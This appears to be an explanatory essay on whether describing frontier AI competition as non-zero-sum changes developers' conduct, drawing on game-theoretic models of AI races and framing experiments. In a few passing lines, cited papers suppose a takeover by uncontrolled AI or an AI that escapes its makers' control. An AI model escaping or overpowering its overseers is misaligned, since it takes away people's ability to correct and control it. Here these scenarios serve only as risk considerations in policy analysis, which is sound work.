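# Does Presenting AI Competition as Non-Zero-Sum Change What Developers Do?

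## What does reframing the AI race mean, and what would count as a change in behaviour?

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers, money and computer chips. Many politicians, investors and executives describe this competition as a race, usually between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Critics think this description does harm. They argue that if developers and governments stopped treating AI as a contest with one winner, companies would take more time over safety and find it easier to cooperate. To judge whether a change of description has ever had that effect on a leading developer,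 we have to look at what the developer did and decide what counts as evidence.

### Terms

A race narrative is an account of AI development as a contest in which being first decides nearly everything and caution means losing. Similarly, a baker might tell the staff that whichever of the town's two bakeries starts opening on Sundays first will end up with all the trade. That may be true, or the town may have enough customers for both.

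In a zero-sum situation, whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two candidates apply for one job. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge are in a non-zero-sum situation, because both can cross if one waits and both may crash if neither does.

Reframing means describing a situation differently without changing its payoffs or rules. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. The odds are the same, but the patient may decide differently.

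An incentive is what someone stands to gain or lose by choosing one option over another, such as the fine on an overdue library book. Raising the fine changes borrowers' incentives, while putting up a poster about neighbours waiting for the book reframes the delay. The two are harder to tell apart in politics, where a persuasive poster might lead the town council to raise the fine.

### Two descriptions of one competition

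On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with its experts' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by claiming that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It called the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose" and the plan "our roadmap to victory".

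The plan bases practical steps on its description of AI as a race. The full text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs the White House budget office to work with federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also asks agencies to limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. But the plan recommends research into why models produce the outputs they do and how to control and test them, so a document can use race language and still support safety research.

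Eleven months later, Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project published the opposite description in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology of essays by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026). Verity Harding, who directs the project, was DeepMind's first global head of policy. Other contributors include the war scholar Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister, Kono Taro. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary, the contributors all argue that the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its capacity to become self-fulfilling.

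Both sides cite the space race. The White House treats it as a contest that America won, and says America should win in AI too. Harding recommends it as a case in which diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into a framework of rules. In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former US diplomat Max Scott cites the 1967 treaty that declared space the "province of all mankind". He also gives a reason to doubt the whole comparison, which is that AI development, unlike the race to the moon, has no endpoint that everyone can recognise.

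But the anthology is mostly about nations, and a claim about nations does not carry over to companies. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle concedes that the leading firms are in "something close to a zero-sum game" for market share, and says the mistake is to project their battle onto states. The historian Niall Ferguson, who thinks the racing is real, also distinguishes two races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US-China race in significant respects a fiction, and places the actual race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work, among mostly American firms.

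This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm developers by describing geopolitics differently, because a customer who moves from one company to another is a gain for one and a loss for the other under any description. But a catastrophe caused by one company's model could hurt them all. Their competition therefore has both zero-sum and non-zero-sum parts, and a fair reframing would have to draw attention to the non-zero-sum parts without denying the others.

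Some people who accept the race narrative also care about safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make caution possible, since the leader could "cash in" part of it on extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the leader will want to use its lead that way. The disagreement is a reason to judge a developer by what it does with its time and money rather than by how it describes the competition.

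### Early studies of race rhetoric

Concern about describing AI development as a race predates the current generation of models. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they examined included stronger incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since research groups in industry were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitions to lead. They also looked for other ways to frame the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) summarised the underlying idea on a conference slide as "Beliefs matter", and listed rhetoric first among the things people could work on immediately.

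The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University then tried to measure talk of an AI race in *Mainframes* (2020). CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI from 2012 to 2019, drawn from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, for a "competition" frame. This included any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether companies or governments, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". CSET sorted each use according to whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change, or criticise the frame itself.

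The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. CSET called the findings provisional, and two of the three outlets it studied are American. CSET also counted words, so the findings don't show whether anyone at a developer acted differently because of them. Although the frame's share of press coverage fell after 2015, competitive framing in politics has overtaken discussion of AI governance since 2022, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

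### Three routes from words to conduct

A description of the AI race can affect the world only by changing what somebody decides. It might change what developers want, what they expect of their rivals, or which laws and institutions are politically possible.

A developer that expects its rivals to press on regardless will see a month of extra testing as a month lost to them, but it has little to lose by testing if it expects them to test too. Talk of a race can encourage the first expectation. Harding, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, says that government leaders who believe in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly", and that since nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". The other side then sees this reaction as proof that the race was real. Rendall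 and colleagues fear this could happen with China. They see no clear sign that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but think it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. However, a developer that would profit from racing even against cautious rivals has no reason to slow down on learning that they are cautious.

Reframing could also change what developers want, because people in companies care about more than profit. Graham Webster of Stanford, interviewed for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, calls the American pursuit of AGI a "heroic narrative", in which one lab reaches the frontier and opens a new era for humanity. He sees little of that in Chinese discussion. Someone who believes this story may want to be first for its own sake. In the anthology, Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member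 of the House of Lords, contrasts the AI sector, which she thinks regards safety as a hurdle, with aviation, which built up a culture of shared vigilance over decades. This is the hardest of the three routes to observe, because motives leave few records and executives have good reason to present their own flatteringly.

The political route can work without changing anyone's mind inside a developer. When Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* identifies this as a central American argument for light regulation, and companies have used it in their lobbying. The argument may also affect policy debates in other countries. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai just as the US plan came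 out, where a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it is a concrete example of a sentence weakening someone's position in a policy debate.

If describing AI as a race can rule out some policies, describing it differently might make them possible. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) reviewed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found them converging on similar aims, such as accountability for automated decisions and cooperation on security, though he had expected them to split along geopolitical lines. He concluded that the two-player picture hides cooperation already under way, while acknowledging that the competition is also real. His documents record what governments and their organisations are aiming for, which is still some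 distance from what frontier developers do day to day.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a new description has taken hold runs from changed words, through promises and costly actions, to changed incentives.

Public statements are the easiest kind of change to make. When Anthropic issued a warning about AI in September 2026, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged readers to take it seriously but not to let it become cover for entrenching American labs. Such a warning could reflect either a change of heart or a bid for advantage. Statements can also make an actor seem more competitive than it is. The US government proclaimed a race but repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently behaved like a racer.

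A promise counts for more because it describes future conduct that outsiders can check. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before it did. But the promise doesn't require OpenAI to do anything differently until someone decides that this condition has been met.

A developer takes a costly action when it gives up time, money, staff or a lead over competitors. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse and released it in stages between February and November. This was a costly action, but a modest one, because GPT-2 was not a commercial product. Delaying a flagship model by nine months today would be a far larger sacrifice.

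A change in incentives alters the payoffs developers face. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Under the bill, a developer that tested carefully would have had less to fear from a rival that skipped the tests, because the rival would have been breaking the law. This kind of change ranks highest because a rule like that outlasts the enthusiasm that produced it. But a new rule is not itself reframing, and it counts in favour of reframing only if describing the race differently helped to get it adopted.

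### The problem of attribution

If a developer slows down soon after its chief executive begins to speak of shared risks, the new outlook may be the cause. But the company may also have had an accident, or have expected a law and acted early to make it less strict. Or it may have run short of computing power and presented the delay as a responsible choice. Anyone who wants to explain why some developers slowed down in 2026 has to distinguish between causes like these.

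The spending of Chinese AI companies shows how easily behaviour can be attributed to the wrong cause. They spend a fraction of what their American rivals do on AGI. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI raised from investors and its stock-market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. One possible explanation is that China has no heroic race story. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, offers a plainer one: with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for these labs to bet everything on scale. Both explanations fit the spending figures, and we could tell them apart only if the shortage ended. If the labs got all the chips they wanted and still declined to bet on scale, the cultural explanation would look much more plausible.

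Five checks help to separate a real effect of reframing from its imitations.

- Timing. The change of description has to come before the change in conduct, and preferably before any accident or bill that could account for it. A company that slows down first and finds the language of shared risk afterwards is explaining itself.
- Rival explanations. For each case one asks what the developer would probably have done under the old description, given the same accidents, threatened laws and supply of chips. Evidence from internal documents, or from a similar company that faced the same pressures and kept the old language, is worth a good deal here.
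- Cost. An action that the developer would have taken anyway for commercial reasons proves little. Delaying a model that was not ready is free.
- Persistence. Restraint that ends when a competitor releases a better product suggests that the old incentive was in charge throughout.
- Whether competitors followed. If the description changed what companies expect of one another, one developer's caution should make the next one's easier. A developer that slows down alone may be perfectly sincere, but it is also paying a price that its rivals are not, and the pressure to stop paying grows with every month that they pull ahead.

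## When can a different description of the competition change a rational choice?

A rational developer compares what it would gain or lose from each option, given what it expects its rivals to do. A new description of the competition can change its choice only by changing its estimates of those gains and losses or its expectations about rivals. We can work out when this would happen using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

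Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented numbers that stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its own survival. Each table shows one developer's payoffs, and its rival faces the same numbers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

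| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the developer thinks its rival will be cautious with probability p. Caution earns 3 if the rival is cautious and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 3p on average. Racing earns 4 if the rival is cautious and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Racing is therefore better by 1, whatever the value of p.

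Making the rival seem more trustworthy doesn't change the rational choice here, because it raises the expected payoffs of racing and caution equally. A penalty on racing would change it only if the penalty exceeded 1. With a penalty of 1.5, racing earns 2.5 against a cautious rival and −0.5 against a racing one, so caution is better whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 0.5, racing is still better in both cases.

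### The assurance game

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers caution if it expects the other to be cautious, and prefers racing otherwise.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Caution is now worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. A developer that puts the chance of a cautious rival at 0.5 expects 2 from caution and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 0.7, it expects 2.8 from caution and 2.7 from racing, so it is cautious. A description that raises the developer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 changes its choice without changing any payoff.

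A larger shift in opinion can have less effect. Raising the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't change the developer's choice, because both figures are below 2/3. The new estimate also has to be right. A developer that wrongly trusts its rival ends up being cautious alone, gets a payoff of 0, and probably won't take that risk again. The rival's choice likewise depends on what it expects the developer to do, so a private change of opinion is much less useful than a public one that each side knows the other has noticed.

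### What moves the threshold

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives the general version of this calculation. A developer's payoff is a if both developers are cautious, b if it alone is cautious, c if it alone races, and d if both race. If p is the probability that the other developer is cautious, caution has the higher expected payoff when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. In an assurance game, this is true when p is above (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

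They used this to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is p. The other four are the payoffs, and in the assurance game above, a favorable one-point change in any of them lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

| Factor | Meaning | Change of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint caution is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 |
| Low exposure | Being cautious alone hurts less | b rises from 0 to 1 |
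| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 |
| Shared downside | A joint race is worse | d falls from 2 to 1 |

To cooperate in this sense, companies only have to keep spending an acceptable amount on safety while they compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain from being early to market but have not raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation and lawsuits make safety failures expensive for the company responsible.

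They also see a role for better information. Companies sometimes fail to cooperate only because they misjudge the payoffs, for example by thinking that their interests conflict more than they do. Correcting the mistake then solves the problem. This is the strongest argument for reframing, but it applies only when companies' beliefs are false. Askell and colleagues concede that companies may overestimate the value of being first, since latecomers can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

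### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also choose how much to test, not just whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

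A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards it. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so skill counts for more than cutting corners when μ is high.

A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. At the model's equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 1/2 with two teams and 4/5 with five. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer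 a disaster caused by its own low safety level.

Extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Enmity is the number a new description could most plausibly change. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, the chance of disaster drops from 1/2 to zero. Developers who came to see a rival's success as tolerable would take more care, even if they expected the rival to behave as before. Promises to share the gains also affect enmity.

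Less intuitively, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when each of the two teams learns its own capability. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

People who favour racing believe that the prize for being first is too large to give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this case in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some other country is racing or soon will be.

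They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 2, in the order used above. They then lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, arguing that a race would bring severe risks, including nuclear instability and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. The result is the same prisoner's dilemma worked through above, in which racing is still better whatever the rival does. To stop a race, someone therefore has to show not only that it would be terrible for everyone, but also that racing alone is worse than joint caution.

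Whether it is worse depends largely on what a lead is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead brings domination. A country whose AI is at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one that is only slightly behind. Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model or by training their own on its outputs. But they leave open whether AI that speeds up AI research would turn a small lead into a large one. These doubts weaken a government's case for racing more than a company's, since a company can profit from a few months at the top of the market without dominating anybody.

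Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would bring domination and conclude that states should not race for it. If superintelligence could defeat any army, rivals might go to war to prevent its completion. Its makers might lose control of it, and if they kept control, they could overthrow their own country's democracy. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it thought another state was racing. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

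Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race. If racing alone is worth 2 and restraint alone 0, restraint has the higher expected payoff when a state sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will hold back. Even unreliable inspections could provide that much confidence.

But another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A state that cares only about survival would build superintelligence, because 10 is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint. Adding the risks of war and of a coup at home would lower that figure. If racing carried a total risk of 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. The argument therefore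 depends on how dangerous the race looks to the side that expects to win it. It also concerns only states, and leaves out the money a company earns from each model it sells along the way.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND tried to build a model that favours neither camp. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

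Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 1.6. If c is 1, both countries race whatever they expect the other to do. If c is 2, caution is rational once a country thinks the probability that the other will be cautious is at least 0.8, which is the gain divided by c.

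This result assumes that the full danger arises as soon as one country accelerates. A country whose rival is racing then adds no danger by joining in, which is why the rival's behavior matters so much. If each accelerating country instead added its own danger, joining in would add just as much whether or not the rival was racing. Expectations about the rival would then not affect the choice, and reassurance would be useless. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the risk. Their assumption seems reasonable for a single AI that escapes control and causes a global catastrophe, but less so for harms such as cyberattacks, which would probably grow with each careless developer.

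Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that people's racing doesn't prove that racing serves them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) gives the example of champions playing hard at chess at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. Their efforts don't turn it into a chess tournament. Grace compares AI developers to cities racing their enemies to drag wooden horses through their gates, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city should leave its horse outside even if every other city is pulling one in.

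The distinction is sound, but it cannot show whether the AI that developers are competing to build will be beneficial or dangerous. A developer that expects benefits may be right, or may expect to make a good deal of money before any harm occurs. Changing its mind would probably take evidence about the dangers of its own models.

Most of these arguments concern countries, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

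If the risk is low enough, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the risk is high enough, a permanent race cannot be an equilibrium, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, the companies might settle into either racing or pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up). In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5 per cent of what it would have earned by racing throughout, but that is enough for a profit-maximising company to refuse. The leader would earn more by slowing down if its rival responded by pacing too.

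Reframing is most likely to work in this middle range, where a company's expectations about its rival determine its choice. But the companies must also be able to see each other's progress. If new models stay secret for a while before release, a company can build a lead before its rival reacts, and a long enough delay makes pacing impossible in much of the middle range. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities increases danger because teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's move. Companies that can respond have a reason to watch each other closely.

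### How to tell the two games apart

A race in progress is poor evidence of which game developers are in, because rational developers race in a prisoner's dilemma and may also race in an assurance game. Developers' statements are not much better evidence, because a developer in either game gains from others' caution and so would say that it would slow down if they did.

A developer's behavior when it has good reason to think its rivals are being cautious is more revealing. In an assurance game it stays cautious, while in a prisoner's dilemma it races. If credible inspections of its competitors led a developer to slow down without the threat of a fine, that would be evidence of an assurance game. If inspections changed nothing and only fines slowed it down, a prisoner's dilemma would be more likely.

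Fear of retaliation can make it hard to tell why a developer is cautious. When the same companies meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, each may hold back because racing today would provoke its rivals to race tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues show that this can sustain caution if the players value future rewards enough, but the players must also be able to detect a breach. The best test is therefore what a developer does when it could race unseen. Internal records showing whether a company with a model unknown to its competitors used its lead for extra testing or for a faster successor would be better evidence than years of public conduct.

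If developers are cautious because they fear retaliation, their caution should weaken as they come to believe that AGI is close, since there may be no next round in which to retaliate. In an assurance game, caution could persist despite that belief, so whether it weakens is another clue to which game developers are in.

### More than two developers

Extra rivals make an assurance game harder to solve. Suppose that one racing company is enough to spoil the benefits of caution for all the others, and that each company decides independently. If a developer has two rivals, each cautious with probability 0.7, the chance that both are cautious is 0.49. This is well below the 2/3 needed, so the description that was persuasive enough for two developers is not enough for three. Each rival would have to be cautious with a probability of about 0.82, or about 0.90 if there were four rivals.

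Companies also differ in strength, and the weaker ones may be playing a different game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. According to the paper's formulas, two equally matched states are in an assurance game if the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

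If one of two developers is far enough ahead to win 80% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause whatever the other does. The developer that is behind prefers to race even if the leader has paused, because racing is its only good chance of winning. Reassuring either one that the other will pause therefore doesn't change its choice. In a field of five or six companies, at least one is always behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind also led to riskier choices in a laboratory race.

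All the companies are more likely to be cautious if their choices are linked. If a single event, such as a treaty or a joint inspection scheme, has a 0.7 probability of making them all cautious together, that probability stays the same however many companies there are. A description of shared danger that reaches each company separately does not have this advantage, unless it leads them to commit at the same time and in view of one another.

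## What do experiments show about framing and about racing?

If a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, describing the competition differently might change that choice by changing the expectation. Psychologists and economists have tested this idea on ordinary people, usually by giving the same game two different names. Other researchers have put people into artificial technology races and recorded when they took risks.

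### One game with two names

In the best-known experiment, which Liberman, Samuels and Ross published in 2004, 48 male college students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for seven rounds. The experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" for some students and the "Community Game" for others, but the payoffs were the same. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game, according to a review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023).

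Liberman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 Israeli pilot trainees and again found more cooperation under the communal name. The trainees predicted that others would cooperate more under that name, but their flight instructors, who weren't playing, predicted no difference. Outsiders may therefore underestimate how much a name affects the people making the decision.

Later results have been mixed. The review lists eleven experiments from 1993 to 2020. One experiment with 204 people found 10.7 points more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Exchange Game, while another with 52 people found 8.9 points less than in a "Banker" game. The effect tends to be weaker in larger groups than in pairs, which matters for an industry with more than two leading developers. It also seems to depend on comparing two opposite names, since none of the earlier experiments that compared a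 special name with a neutral one found a statistically significant difference.

### Do names change preferences or expectations?

A friendly name might make people kinder, or it might make them expect kindness from others. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tried to find out which. If a name makes people kinder, it should still affect what they do when they already know what their partner has done, but if it only changes what they expect, it should have no effect then.

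In their first experiment, 448 students in Stockholm each made a single choice for real money. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 Swedish kronor (about $7 at the time), and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 5 and the defector 80. When both players chose freely, 26.4% cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9% in the "Community Game".

In other pairs, a computer chose on behalf of a partner who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name, but the students didn't know that rate. The name made almost no difference in these pairs. Students cooperated 26.8% of the time in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game.

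The students might have cooperated in the original version because they wanted to look generous. To check, the team let the passive partner see the game and the student's choice, but the name still had no effect. Finally, they had one player move before the other. The second player stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they did not have to guess what the first player would do. The name made no significant difference to either player's choices.

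Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names change people's beliefs about each other, not their preferences. Many people will cooperate with a cooperative partner even when defecting would earn them more. For them, a prisoner's dilemma in money is an assurance game, and the name helps two strangers guess whether the other will cooperate. The computer result complicates this account, because the computer also cooperated more under the friendlier name. The team prefers the explanation that people want to reward a partner who has chosen to cooperate, and they can learn nothing about the partner from a computer's move.

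The follow-up experiments used students from only one of the two original universities. At that university, the name had raised cooperation from 20.7% to 34.6%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The follow-ups were so small that they could have missed an effect of that size, so their null results are only suggestive.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which people contributed more to a group under the Wall Street name than under the Community name. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the players believed about each other. This also suggests that a name's effect depends on what people think others will make of it.

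In a dictator game, one person divides money and the other has no say, so expectations about the other person matter little. *Investigating Dishonesty* cites one study in which the name of such a game made no difference and another in which describing the division as a tax changed behavior. Some descriptions may therefore affect people's preferences, particularly those that remind people of their politics.

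If names mostly work through expectations, a developer that can observe what its rivals are doing has less use for a description of them.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The 2023 review accompanied a new experiment with 188 people in Zürich. In groups of four, each person received 20 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The researchers called this the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just the "Game".

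In a single round, the game's name made no significant difference to contributions. Over ten rounds with changing groups, people contributed an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game, 8.3 in the neutral game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. First-round contributions were similar across the three games, but in the Wall Street Game they fell by 56% over the ten rounds.

The game's name mattered mainly to people who had shown in an earlier task that they cared about a stranger's payoff. In the Community Game, these people gave 76% of their points in the first round and 67% in the last. In the Wall Street Game, they gave 49% in the first round and 29% in the last. More selfish participants cut their contributions under both names. But the team held only two sessions for each name and mixed the participants within a session, so a few generous people could have raised everyone's contributions.

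Enforcement may also make a description more effective. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* compared moral and neutral wording in games where players could punish each other. Moral wording raised cooperation in an experiment where partners punished people who had exploited them, but not in one where partners didn't. The two experiments might have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people take a norm more seriously when breaking it has consequences for them.

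### Messages about a US–China arms race

The researchers Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about AI itself in a survey in June 2018, and published the results in January 2019. As they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told all their American respondents that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some respondents then read a short news article with one of three messages:

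- America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated how much they agreed that America should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. None of the messages changed support for cooperation much.

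This is weak evidence that warnings work. With six combinations of message and statement, one positive result could easily be due to chance, and the article quoting Hawking contained the same warning but did not have the same effect. Respondents also saw less conflict between the two policies than the researchers' wording implied. Respondents' answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, and many wanted both more weapons and more cooperation.

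More importantly for reframing, even the people who read no article had just heard that an arms race was beginning. The survey therefore compared the effects of additional messages on people who already knew the race narrative, and could not show what they would have thought without it.

Surveys from July 2026 give more recent evidence of public opinion, but they don't show how race language affects it. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans think it is extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Three times as many named China as named the United States as the more advanced country, though many weren't sure. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people in seven countries to judge possible rules for AI. On average, respondents favored the kind of rules that critics of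 the race narrative hope for, preferring safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

### A race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied racing directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, recruited online. Each person represented a company competing with another for "technological supremacy".

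In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

Players also earned a little in each round. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

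A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. A losing player faced no such risk.

These rules make a little risk-taking very tempting. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback but raises the prize from 50 to 100. If both players always play unsafe, they do much worse on average than if both always play safe when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, but slightly better when the maximum risk is 10%.

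| Maximum risk | People | Unsafe moves from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data did not support them. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but there was practically no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't. In a version with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, people played unsafely significantly more often.

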